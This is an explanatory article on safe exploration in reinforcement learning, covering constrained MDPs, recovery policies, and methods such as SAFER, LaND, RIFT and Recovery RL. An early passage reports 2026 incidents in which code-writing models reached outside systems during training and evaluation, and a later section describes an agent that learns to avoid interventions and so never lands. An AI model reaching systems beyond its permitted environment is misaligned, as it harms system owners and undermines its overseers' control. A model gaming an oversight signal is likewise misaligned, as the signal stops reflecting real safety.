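# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: adjusting a policy after near-failures without trying unsafe actions

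## What safe exploration asks of a learning agent

Safe exploration is the problem of how a reinforcement learning agent can gather the experience it needs without causing serious harm. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program called the agent improves by acting and observing the results. The agent may steer a robot, control a gas turbine or write and run software. Some of its possible actions could wreck a machine, injure a person or intrude on someone else's computer, and an inexperienced agent cannot tell which. The problem is hardest after a near-failure, when the agent has new evidence of danger and should change its behaviour, but has not yet tested the alternative.

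### Learning by trial and error

At each time step, the agent observes a state $s$ (for a robot, perhaps its position and speed), takes an action $a$, and receives a reward $r$, a number that measures how well it is doing at its task. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. This setup is a Markov decision process. The agent's policy $\pi$ is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Today the policy is usually a neural network.

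The usual yardstick for a policy is its value function,

$$V_r^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right],$$

which is the total reward to expect from starting in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away has about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same total when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

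At first the agent does not know how the environment responds to its actions, so it has to estimate the value of each action from what happened when it acted. If it never tries an action, it will not find out whether that action is better than the one it currently prefers. Learning algorithms therefore mix exploitation (taking the action that looks best) with exploration (trying others). A common method is to act at random on a small share of steps. If that share is 5 per cent, the agent takes about fifty random actions in an episode of 1,000 steps. A bad action in a video game only forces a restart, but on a turbine it may destroy the machine. Even an agent whose final policy is flawless may have committed many training-time violations, meaning breaches of the safety constraint while it was still learning.

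Software agents have raised the same problem. Companies use reinforcement learning to train language models that write and run code, and in 2026 some of these models reached computer systems outside their test environments. After one such incident in July, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, when a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. On 30 November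 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the initial training of its next model would start in January, at least six weeks late. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he attributed the delay to a higher safety standard and not to any incident.

### Reward, cost and the safety budget

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but the designer then has to decide how much harm a success is worth. If the penalty is too small, the best policy will crash now and then to go faster, and if it is too large, the best policy may be to stand still. Most research on safe exploration instead measures harm separately from reward. The agent receives a cost $c(s,a)$ that counts harm or constraint violations, and a safety budget $d$ caps the total cost.

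The result is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. In the form that Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use, the goal is to find

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[V_r^{\pi}(s_0)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[V_c^{\pi}(s_0)\right] \le d,$$

where $s_0$ is a randomly drawn starting state and $V_c^{\pi}$ is the value function with cost in place of reward. In words: earn as much reward as possible among the policies whose expected discounted cost stays within the budget. No amount of reward can buy extra cost.

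The formula constrains only the final policy. Safe exploration applies the constraint throughout learning, so if the agent uses policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_N$ in successive episodes, every one of them must stay within the budget. Wendl and colleagues see the central problem as allowing early policies to perform poorly at the task while requiring them to be no less safe than the last one.

### Average harm, chance of failure, no failure at all

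A budget on expected cost limits only the average, so policies that behave very differently can all meet it. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step in contact with a wall, the budget is 0.1 per episode, and there is no discounting. One policy touches the wall for a single step in 10 per cent of episodes. Another touches it for ten steps in 1 per cent of episodes. Both have an expected cost of 0.1 and meet the budget, although the first is ten times as likely to touch the wall in a given episode.

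A designer who cares about that chance can limit it directly, for instance by allowing contact in at most 5 per cent of episodes. Under this limit, the policy that brushes the wall fails and the other passes. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a more general version, requiring the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold to stay below a set level.

A constraint on expected total cost can also limit the probability of failure, though the converse does not hold. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to choose such a cost. Suppose an episode has $T+1$ steps and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable probability of entering an unsafe state. Each unsafe step costs $1 - \frac{\delta}{T+1}$ and each safe step costs $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$, so an episode with $N$ unsafe steps has a total cost of $N - \delta$. If the expected total is at most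 zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$. Since $N$ is a non-negative whole number, the probability that it is at least 1 cannot exceed its expected value, so the probability of entering an unsafe state is also at most $\delta$.

The converse does not hold. The policy that grinds along the wall in one episode out of a hundred meets a 1 per cent limit on failure probability, yet its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, ten times what the cost constraint would allow. A designer who relies on this construction will therefore reject some acceptable policies. Discounting also reduces the weight of late failures. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1 per cent of a collision at the start. A policy that meets the discounted constraint can therefore have a failure probability above $\delta$, though the possible excess vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches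 1.

A stricter rule is that the agent never enters an unsafe state. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the typical case of a minimum distance that a robot must keep from every obstacle. It notes that such rules are much harder to learn under than a budget, since the policy has to comply at every step regardless of random events. If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no policy can comply with certainty. Engineers therefore often enforce the rule with a filter outside the learning algorithm that checks each action before the machine carries it out. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a variant between this rule and the average budget, in which the total cost of each episode has to stay below a threshold. Under that variant, the ten-step scrape along the wall would breach a threshold of 5, however rare it was.

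The budget on expected cost remains the most common choice. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) links its popularity to convenience, because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward and the same learning methods can estimate both. Published guarantees need careful reading because this budget limits an average. For example, Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy used in training keeps its expected cost within the budget. Here $\delta$ is the maximum chance that any of those policies exceeds the budget, not the chance of a crash in a given episode.

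### States with no way out

A rule against entering unsafe states needs a definition of which states are unsafe. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour ten metres from a wall has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) calls a transition between states fatal if its reward falls below a safety threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy starting from it can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur. A state is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe. An agent in a critical state can still get back to safety if it acts correctly, but in a supercritical state even correct actions may not be enough.

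Their test problem is a simplified gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. At each step the agent can raise the fuel level $f$ by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or leave it alone. The humming $h$ then becomes $2f$ times its previous value, subject to a small minimum, so it grows whenever fuel is above 0.5 and dies down below that. The reward is

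$$r = 4f^2 - \left(\frac{h - f/5}{5}\right)^2,$$

and a transition is fatal if the reward is below −1. Suppose the turbine has reached a fuel level of 0.9 and humming of 3, and the agent cuts fuel as fast as it can. The published equations give the following course:

| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 3.00 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 5.10 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 8.16 | 0.00 |
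| 3 | 0.75 | 12.24 | −3.60 |

The turbine suffers a fatal transition three steps after the start, even though the starting reward is more than twice the long-run average of the best possible policy, which is 1.166. An agent that judged safety by the current reward would have rated the starting state excellent. Every other sequence of actions leaves the humming even higher, and once humming passes about 11, no fuel level keeps the reward above −1. Getting fuel down to 0.5 would have taken eight steps.

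Hans and colleagues combine a backup policy with a safety function. The backup policy, which later work often calls a recovery policy, leads the system back to safe states. The safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took a given action and then handed control to the backup policy. It is an early relative of the safety critic, a learned estimate of the future cost or failure probability that follows an action. In two simulated experiments, the agent explored large parts of the state space without a fatal transition, and one learning method matched the optimal average reward using the resulting data. However, the turbine model has only two state variables and no randomness, and Hans and colleagues leave open how to estimate the safety function's errors.

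Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* addresses a different risk, that the agent will get stuck. Most theoretical guarantees for exploration assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity that real environments rarely have. For example, a crawling robot searching an earthquake site can wedge itself in rubble and be unable to continue, even though it is undamaged.

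They illustrate this on a grid where each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can descend any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights only of squares next to those it has visited. A standard explorer, drawn towards unknown squares, drops into pits and cannot get out. The safe explorer moves only if its current map contains a guaranteed route back, and it eventually uncovers the whole region it can explore reversibly. It may refuse a move early on and accept it later, once it has found a way back. The comparison uses a few example maps and reports no failure rates, so it shows how the method works but not how often it would matter. Computing the best safe exploration plan is also intractable in general (NP-hard), and the grid results rely on an approximation.

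The two concerns overlap but are not the same. A pit may be harmless, and so not supercritical, but an agent that requires a way back still has to avoid it. A route back to the starting point is also of little use if following it does damage. Both concerns imply that a safety judgement has to cover both the state itself and what the agent can still do from it.

### What counts as a near-failure

An agent that stays out of supercritical states may still come close to them, and it gets most of its information about danger from those episodes. A near-failure, or near miss, is an episode that comes close to failure without failing. Researchers identify these episodes by different signs.

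The most direct sign of a near-failure is a small safety margin, such as when the robot passed two centimetres from the obstacle or the turbine's reward fell to −0.9 when the limit was −1. Because margins come in degrees, the agent can learn that one manoeuvre came closer to failure than another. But a margin is useful only if the quantity the designer measures reflects the danger. In the turbine example, the immediate reward was almost 4 points above the threshold when damage had already become unavoidable.

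Other systems treat an intervention as the sign of a near-failure. An intervention is any moment when something other than the policy in training decides the action, such as an emergency brake or a recovery policy. This gives a clear yes-or-no record, but the record depends as much on what triggers the intervention as on the actual danger. If a brake is too sensitive, harmless episodes are recorded as near-failures, and if it reacts too late, real near-failures are missed.

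In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the natural sign of a near-failure is a safety budget that is almost used up. The algorithm of Wendl and colleagues adds the cost so far in an episode to a cautious estimate of the cost still to come, and switches to a conservative policy when the sum reaches the budget. However, many small harms can also use up the budget, even if none of them was a close call in the everyday sense.

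### Why the agent needs prior knowledge

An agent cannot tell from near-failures alone whether a place it has not visited is safe. Suppose two buildings are identical in every corridor a robot has visited, but in one of them the next corridor ends in an open stairwell. The robot's data are the same in both buildings, so it risks a fall if it enters the corridor and may never learn its task if it stays out. An ordinary agent would learn about the stairwell through repeated falls, but an agent that must never fail needs some knowledge of where danger lies that it did not get by trial and error.

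That knowledge can be a baseline policy that the designers know or assume to be safe, though it is usually not the best at the task. Industrial plants often have such a policy in their existing controller. For the turbine, Hans and colleagues used a rule that raises fuel at or below 0.4 and lowers it above that, which lets the humming die down. Wendl and colleagues get theirs from earlier data or a simulator, and assume it would stay within the budget in every version of the environment that the prior information allows.

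Designers can also assume smoothness, which means that similar situations have similar outcomes. If the safety margin can change by at most 4 units per metre, and the agent measures a margin of 2 units where it stands, then every point within half a metre is safe, even points it has never visited. With a model of the environment, the agent can predict the outcome of an action before taking it, ideally with an estimate of the prediction's error. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that such a model must connect states, so that the agent can make informed guesses about an unseen state from its neighbours. A danger detector, such as a distance sensor wired to a brake, can recognise trouble in time even if the agent cannot predict it.

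Weak prior knowledge mostly limits how freely the agent can explore. When Hans and colleagues replaced the turbine's hand-written controller with a backup policy learned from a demonstration of only 324 transitions, the agent rejected actions earlier than necessary and explored a smaller area, but it remained safe. Wrong prior knowledge compromises safety, because the agent can treat unsafe points as safe. If the margin can actually change by 8 units per metre, the half-metre circle contains points where the margin is already gone, and the calculation does not show this.

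### Where a limit can act

A designer with some prior knowledge still has to decide which part of the learning process to restrain with it. One option is the policy update, the step in which the algorithm adjusts the neural network after new experience. Because all states share the same network, a correction after a near miss in one corner of a warehouse can change how the robot drives in another corner, where nothing was wrong. An algorithm can reduce that risk by keeping each new policy close to the previous one. Algorithms often measure this closeness with the KL divergence, which here measures how much the two policies' probability distributions over actions differ.

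A limit can instead apply to the choice of action. The task policy, which is learning to earn reward, can then change freely, while a separate mechanism checks each action it proposes and substitutes a safer one when necessary. The protection depends on the check and the substitute, and may disappear if someone later runs the task policy without them.

The agent must also choose what data to collect. It keeps to a safe set, the states, actions or policy settings that it can currently certify as safe under its assumptions, and uses what it observes there to extend the set. The turbine agent of Hans and colleagues, for example, tried every action it judged safe in the states nearest its starting point before moving on to the states those actions had revealed. An agent that only restrains its policy updates has no such plan for collecting data. Wendl and colleagues argue that many methods that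 keep every successive policy within the safety constraint neglect which experience would be most informative, and so often cannot guarantee finding the best safe policy.

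## SAFER: a robot that learns from emergency braking instead of crashes

Researchers at Apple developed SAFER, a collision-avoidance system for mobile robots (Srouji, Thomas and colleagues, 2022). An automatic brake stops the robot when its predicted path runs into an obstacle, and a learned policy receives a penalty each time the brake comes on. The policy can therefore learn from near-failures that might otherwise have been crashes. The researchers trained it on a real robot in an office rather than in a simulator.

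The robot balances itself on wheels, and a human driver steers it. A lidar (a laser scanner) measures the distance to obstacles in every direction, and ultrasonic sensors help detect glass. SAFER corrects the driver's commands near obstacles and leaves them unchanged in open space.

### Two look-ahead distances

At each control step, SAFER predicts where the robot will go if it keeps its present speed and rate of turn. It first checks the part of this path that the robot would cover in the time

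$$t_p = t_r + \frac{v}{2a_{\max}},$$

where $t_r$ is the system's reaction time of 0.1 seconds, $v$ is the robot's speed and $a_{\max}$ is the strongest braking it can manage. At constant speed the robot covers $v\,t_r + v^2/(2a_{\max})$ in this time, which is exactly its stopping distance. If an obstacle lies within that distance, the robot brakes as hard as it can.

If the way is clear, SAFER checks again over $2t_p$. If it finds an obstacle at this longer range, it replaces the driver's command with one from the learned policy instead of triggering the brake. Suppose the robot travels at 0.5 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Then $t_p$ is 0.35 seconds, the brake responds to obstacles up to 17.5 centimetres ahead, and the policy takes over for obstacles between 17.5 and 35 centimetres. Srouji and colleagues chose a factor of 2 because with a longer look-ahead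 the policy would override the driver too often.

The braking calculation includes no safety margin and assumes every obstacle is stationary, so a robot that brakes for an approaching person may stop too late.

### A price on every braking

The policy learns with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t = -35\,\sigma_{t+1} - 10\,J(v_c, \omega_c),$$

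where $\sigma_{t+1}$ is 1 if the robot brakes hard at the next step and 0 otherwise. $J$ rates the corrected command, which consists of a speed $v_c$ and a turning rate $\omega_c$:

$$J = 0.4\,(v_{\max} - v_c) + 0.4\,\big(|v_c - v_{\text{ref}}| + |\omega_c - \omega_{\text{ref}}|\big) + \frac{0.2}{\text{dist}}.$$

The policy loses reward for driving slowly, for departing from the driver's command $(v_{\text{ref}}, \omega_{\text{ref}})$ and for passing close to obstacles. The last penalty depends on the smallest gap between any obstacle and the robot's path over the longer look-ahead. An obstacle 1 metre from the path lowers the reward by 2 points per step, one at 25 centimetres lowers it by 8, and a hard braking lowers it by 35.

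SAFER trains its policy to balance speed and obedience to the driver against a penalty for braking. It has no separate cost signal or safety budget, and its reward formula has no term specifically for collisions.

### Trying to crash on purpose

A careful driver seldom triggers the brake, so a policy trained only on careful driving would see few penalties. During training, the driver therefore followed set routes and also tried to crash the robot. This produced near-failures much more often, and the brake was there to keep them from becoming crashes.

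Srouji and colleagues write that their setup minimises crashes during training, but they do not report how many crashes occurred or how long training lasted. Their later tests suggest there were some. When a driver spent ten minutes trying to crash a robot that had only the automatic brake, the robot collided 5 times. Early in training, when the policy added little to the brake's protection, the robot was probably about as vulnerable to collisions. The number of crashes during training is the most important missing figure because the method's main attraction is safe learning.

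### A narrow search around the policy's proposal

Before acting on the policy's command, SAFER runs a small version of the dynamic window approach. This established planning method lists the combinations of speed and turning rate the robot can reach in the next instant, predicts the path for each and picks the best. A full search compares 2,500 combinations and takes 100 milliseconds.

SAFER searches only near the policy's proposal. Its search window is 5 per cent as wide as the full one in both speed and turning rate, and it tests a tenth as many values of each. This gives 25 combinations, spaced twice as closely as in the full search. SAFER picks the one with the lowest $J$, and the whole calculation takes 20 milliseconds. Because every candidate is close to the policy's proposal, the search can refine a reasonable proposal but cannot correct a bad one.

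### Tests in an unfamiliar part of the office

Srouji and colleagues tested four versions of the system in a part of the office that the robot had not seen in training. All four had the automatic brake. One had only the brake, one added the full search, one added the learned policy without a search, and the last was SAFER.

In two of the tests, a simple program drove the robot to keep human habits out of the results. The program held the throttle at maximum and swung the steering from side to side. The robot's starting angle varied at random by up to 45 degrees either way. In one test, the robot had to enter a room through a partly closed door. In the other, a person walked straight towards it along a corridor, and the robot had to get past and carry on. Each version made 30 attempts at each test. An experienced operator then drove each version for an hour along difficult routes, past furniture,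 glass and people.

| System | Doorway: successes / collisions | Person: successes / collisions | Collisions in one hour | Hard brakings in one hour | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake only | 0 / 3 | 0 / 9 | 4 | 27 | 0.31 |
| Brake and full search | 23 / 2 | 22 / 3 | 2 | 7 | 0.44 |
| Brake and policy | 19 / 5 | 23 / 6 | 3 | 8 | 0.53 |
| SAFER | 27 / 0 | 28 / 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.51 |

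With no safety system, the operator had 14 collisions in the hour. The brake alone cut this to 4, a fall of 71 per cent. (Srouji and colleagues report a 64 per cent reduction in their text, which would fit 5 collisions, but their table lists 4.) The brake also slowed the robot by a third, and the robot never got through the door or past the person, because the brake can only stop it. SAFER had the fewest collisions and hard brakings in every test and was faster than the robot with no safety system. In a further ten minutes in which the operator tried to crash, SAFER had no collisions, compared with 5 for the brake alone.

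The gain came from combining the learned policy with the search. Without the search, the same policy had 3 collisions in the hour, while the full search without learning had 2 and also did better at the doorway. It is unclear how much the braking penalty contributed, because no version of the policy was trained without it. A policy that learned only from speed, distance and the driver's commands might have done nearly as well.

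The counts are small, so the difference between one collision and two in an hour of driving could easily be luck, and 30 attempts without a collision do not rule out a collision rate of several per cent.

### Learning from real crashes

The most direct alternative is to let the robot crash. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) crashed a small drone 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments, over 40 hours of flight. The drone flew straight in a random direction until its accelerometer registered an impact, then returned to its starting point and tried another direction. A neural network learned to distinguish images from early in each flight, labelled as clear, from images just before impact, labelled as dangerous. To steer, the drone applied the network to the left part, the whole and the right part of its camera image and turned towards the side that looked clearer.

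In all six test environments, the drone flew further before a collision than one that steered by estimated depth. In a corridor with a glass door, it averaged 27.9 metres, compared with 3.1 for the depth-based drone. Human pilots who saw only the camera image did better in four of the six environments, but the drone beat them in a plain hallway, with 115.2 metres to their 95.7. Each figure is an average of only five flights, and two of the six environments had also appeared in training.

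A crash is clear evidence that the preceding action was dangerous. Gandhi and colleagues also point out that human pilots avoid crashes, so recordings of good flying contain almost no examples of what to avoid. But the method depends on crashes doing little harm. The drone's protective hull was inexpensive to replace, whereas a car crash could destroy an expensive vehicle or kill someone.

### Learning from human takeovers

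A human supervisor can give the warning instead of an automatic brake. In *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), a wheeled robot drove along pavements while a person followed with a remote control. The person took over whenever the robot hit an obstacle, entered the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do so, then returned it to the pavement and let it continue. Over 17.4 kilometres and 6 hours, the person took over 1,926 times, roughly once every 9 metres.

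A neural network learned from these records to predict how likely a takeover was at each coming step, given a camera image and a planned series of steering commands. Takeovers were rare in the data, so half of each training batch came from sequences that ended in one. While driving, the robot compared thousands of steering plans, executed the first command of the plan with the lowest total predicted takeover probability, and then planned again.

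On 2.3 kilometres of new pavement, LaND averaged 87.5 metres between takeovers. A policy that imitated the recorded driving, except for the last 2 metres before each takeover, averaged 13.4 metres. In a separate test, Kahn and colleagues ran the robot along 1.3 kilometres, trained it further on data from that run and ran it again, and the average rose from 101 to 218 metres. Since the second run covered the same pavement, the improvement may not carry over fully to other places. The data also include collisions, so LaND learned from failures as well as near-failures.

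Constant supervision takes a lot of human labour. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce it by training a program to imitate a person's decisions to step in, after that person had overseen an agent in Atari video games for four hours. The program prevented every catastrophe when catastrophes were simple to recognise, but Saunders and colleagues concluded that more complex environments would still require too much initial human labour. An automatic brake avoids this labour, but someone has to build a detector that works before learning begins.

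### Which action was the mistake?

SAFER assigns the braking penalty to the action one step before the brake comes on, although the mistake may have happened earlier. In the gas turbine example from Hans and colleagues, damage was already unavoidable three steps before it occurred. Soft actor-critic can pass a penalty back to earlier actions through its estimates of future reward, but it needs enough data to learn those estimates.

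*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) spreads the penalty out from the start. It trains a robot arm on tasks such as inserting a peg and routing a cable, with a person ready to take over. The reward for the step $i$ places before the last autonomous step is reduced by $\lambda\rho^i$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty and $\rho$, which is at most 1, sets how quickly it fades. With $\rho = 0.5$, the last step before a takeover gets the full penalty, the one before it half and the one before that a quarter. Only the first few takeovers in an episode count, so that the penalties in a bad episode do not outweigh the reward for completing the task.

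Iavorskaia and colleagues' method also limits how far behaviour can change. The arm keeps a fixed policy learned from 20 demonstrations, and the new training only adds a correction to that policy's actions. The correction starts at zero, and larger corrections reduce the reward. When the researchers removed one component at a time, they found that the takeover penalty made training substantially more efficient, while training the arm directly on the person's corrective movements mattered more for final performance. This kind of comparison is missing for SAFER's braking penalty, though these experiments involved human takeovers and a different machine.

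Human drivers also often react late, so a car that copies them learns to react late. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took 11,162 recorded takeovers from production cars in three Chinese cities and shifted each driver's correction earlier by between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. They also added variations on the car's own plans. A second neural network then chose among these options, and the car trained on the network's choices. In 587 reconstructed traffic scenes, the car's success rate rose from 70.87 to 81.60 per cent, compared with 75.30 per cent for plain imitation of the recordings. The other vehicles in these scenes followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test does not show how traffic would respond to the new behaviour.

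### False alarms and missed dangers

If the policy heads for a wall but would have turned at the last moment, SAFER still brakes, and the policy loses the same 35 points as if a crash had been certain. Enough of these false alarms could teach it to avoid passable places, such as narrow doorways. Srouji and colleagues acknowledge that some brakings are false alarms and treat the signal as deliberately cautious, but they do not report how many. SAFER's success at the doorway suggests that false alarms did little harm there.

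Human takeovers are no more reliable as a sign of danger. *Q-OIL* (2026) studied eight people supervising simulated robots in training and found that they tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections.

One remedy is to filter the alarms before learning from them. *DRARL* (2025) looks for a reason behind each takeover of a self-driving taxi and leaves the policy unchanged if it finds none. Ren and colleagues changed the training target only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only when another option scored clearly higher than the recorded path. This replaced about 34 per cent of the targets in that period. When they dropped both restrictions, the share of replaced targets rose to 78 per cent and success fell from 81.39 to 79.36 per cent. Success fell further, to 76.31 per cent, under a training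 rule that always treats the recorded takeover as the better choice. That rule was modelled on *TakeAD* (2025), which fine-tunes a driving policy to prefer the expert's takeover.

Missed dangers are harder to correct because they don't appear in the data. SAFER's brake and the distance term in its reward depend on the same sensor readings. If a tabletop juts out above the lidar's scanning height and the ultrasonic sensors miss it too, the robot hits the table without braking. The measured distance stays large, so the policy may even receive a good reward for driving fast, and more training would only reinforce the behaviour. The accelerometer on Gandhi and colleagues' drone would have registered such an impact.

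### Avoiding the alarm instead of the danger

An agent can learn only what to stop doing from an alarm, even an accurate one. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show this problem with a simulated spacecraft that has to land. An emergency stop ends the attempt if the craft descends too fast near the ground. They trained it with RLIF, an earlier method that *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes as giving a negative reward when an intervention starts. The craft learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

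This is because many different policies can avoid the same alarm. If a supervisor stops the agent whenever it departs from the best action, only the best policy avoids intervention, so avoiding the alarm amounts to doing the task. But if the supervisor intervenes only for one bad action in one state, almost any policy avoids intervention. Most designers would want an emergency brake to respond only to serious danger, which is closer to the second case.

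LaND largely avoided this problem because its robot controlled only its heading and could not avoid takeovers by standing still. In SAFER, the other reward terms discourage standing still. If the top speed is 1 metre per second and the driver commands full speed, a policy that holds the robot still loses 8 points per step, before counting distance, so five such steps lose more points than one hard braking.

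Pronovost and colleagues propose a more general remedy for cases where no task reward is available. Their method, RIFT, starts from a prior policy $\pi_0$ that already has some idea of the task, and looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right].$$

Here $\phi$ is the probability of an intervention, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the new and old policies' action distributions, and $\omega$ sets how strongly departures from the old policy are penalised. The agent changes its behaviour where that prevents interventions and otherwise stays close to what it did before. The spacecraft learned to land with RIFT. RIFT also worked when alarms came several steps late, which made RLIF perform worse, and it outperformed RLIF when there were many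 false positives and misses.

The knowledge in its prior policy limits how useful RIFT can be. When Pronovost and colleagues gave it a prior that had learned only from the alarm, the success rate stayed near 50 per cent. In all their experiments, a trained program or a simple physical rule replaced the human supervisor, so they did not test RIFT with people, who might lose patience with a slow robot.

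## Recovery RL: handing control to a second policy near danger

An agent penalized for interventions has to balance its task against avoiding the penalty within a single policy, which is how the simulated spacecraft learned never to land. Recovery RL instead trains a task policy only to earn reward and a separate recovery policy only to get out of danger. A safety critic, trained beforehand on examples of failure, determines which policy controls the robot at each step.

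*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk from a fridge. If it tips the carton over, someone has to clean up before the robot can carry on, so every failure also takes up training time. But a robot that has never spilled anything has no data on what leads to a spill. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore give the robot recorded failures before it starts on the task.

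### How a failure signal spreads backwards

Each recorded state has a label that shows whether it violates the constraint. A violation ends the episode. The critic learns to satisfy the equation

$$Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a violation,} \\ \gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s',a')\right] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

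Here $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. If the robot is already violating a constraint, the risk is 1. Otherwise, it is the expected risk at the next step multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ between 0 and 1. The combined policy $\pi$ uses the recovery policy near danger and the task policy elsewhere.

Suppose a recorded run has a robot driving straight into a wall in three steps. Thananjeyan and colleagues used $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.5$ for their maze task. If every estimate starts at zero, and each round of training recalculates all of them from the previous round, the signal moves back one step per round:

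| Training round | Three steps before the wall | Two steps before | One step before | At the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

A neural network moves only part of the way towards its target at each update, so it needs many more rounds than this. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the critic for 10,000 steps before the robot began its task.

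The recovery policy takes over when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, which was 0.15 in the maze. In the example, it would take over two steps before the wall but not three. The discount factor and the threshold together determine how early this happens. On a surgical robot, the researchers set the discount factor to 0.55 and the threshold to 0.05, so an inevitable collision would trigger recovery five steps ahead.

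The threshold applies to a discounted estimate of risk, so it can't be read as a probability of failure. In the maze, the estimate is 0.125 both for a collision that is certain to happen in three steps and for a one-in-four chance of a collision at the next step. A discount factor closer to 1 brings the estimate closer to the true probability and gives earlier warning. However, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising it too far made the high-risk area spread until the critic's estimates barely distinguished safe states from unsafe ones.

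### Two policies for one robot

At every step, the task policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk. If the risk is within the threshold, the robot takes that action. Otherwise, it takes one from the recovery policy. Because the check comes before the action, it can block a dangerous move while the robot is still in a safe position.

The recovery policy learns to choose the actions with the lowest estimated risk. In the model-free version, a neural network learns this choice directly. In the model-based version, the robot uses a learned model of its environment to predict several steps ahead and picks the sequence of actions with the lowest total risk. In both versions, the robot only has to reach somewhere safe nearby, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's explorer needed a guaranteed route back.

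The skill of the recovery policy affects where the danger zone begins. Suppose an action in the maze would take the robot within one step of the wall. If a collision is then certain, the action's risk is 0.25 and the robot does not carry it out. If the recovery policy can turn the robot away in four cases out of five, the risk is only 0.05 and the action is allowed. A better recovery policy therefore gives the task policy more freedom, but a critic that overestimates the recovery policy's skill will allow actions that are too risky. To reduce this danger, the researchers trained two critics and used the higher risk estimate.

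### Six simulations and a surgical robot

Four of the six simulated tasks involved steering a point past obstacles or through a maze, in one case using only camera images. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. In one of these two, a second arm swept through the workspace.

To collect failures for the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at random positions and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For the block tasks, they guided the gripper towards the blocks and added random movements when it got close. The table gives the size of each dataset and the share of later violations that occurred when the recovery policy was already in control.

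| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation | Recovery already active (model-free / model-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | too few violations |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | too few violations |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% / 86% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% / 58% |
| Block extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 95% / 98% |
| Block extraction, moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55% / 27% |
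| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% / not tested |

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods that train a single policy for both reward and safety. They scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations, adding one to each count. In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method, averaged over ten runs. The model-free version did much worse than the model-based one on the block tasks, perhaps because the model-based version's planning made up for errors in the critic.

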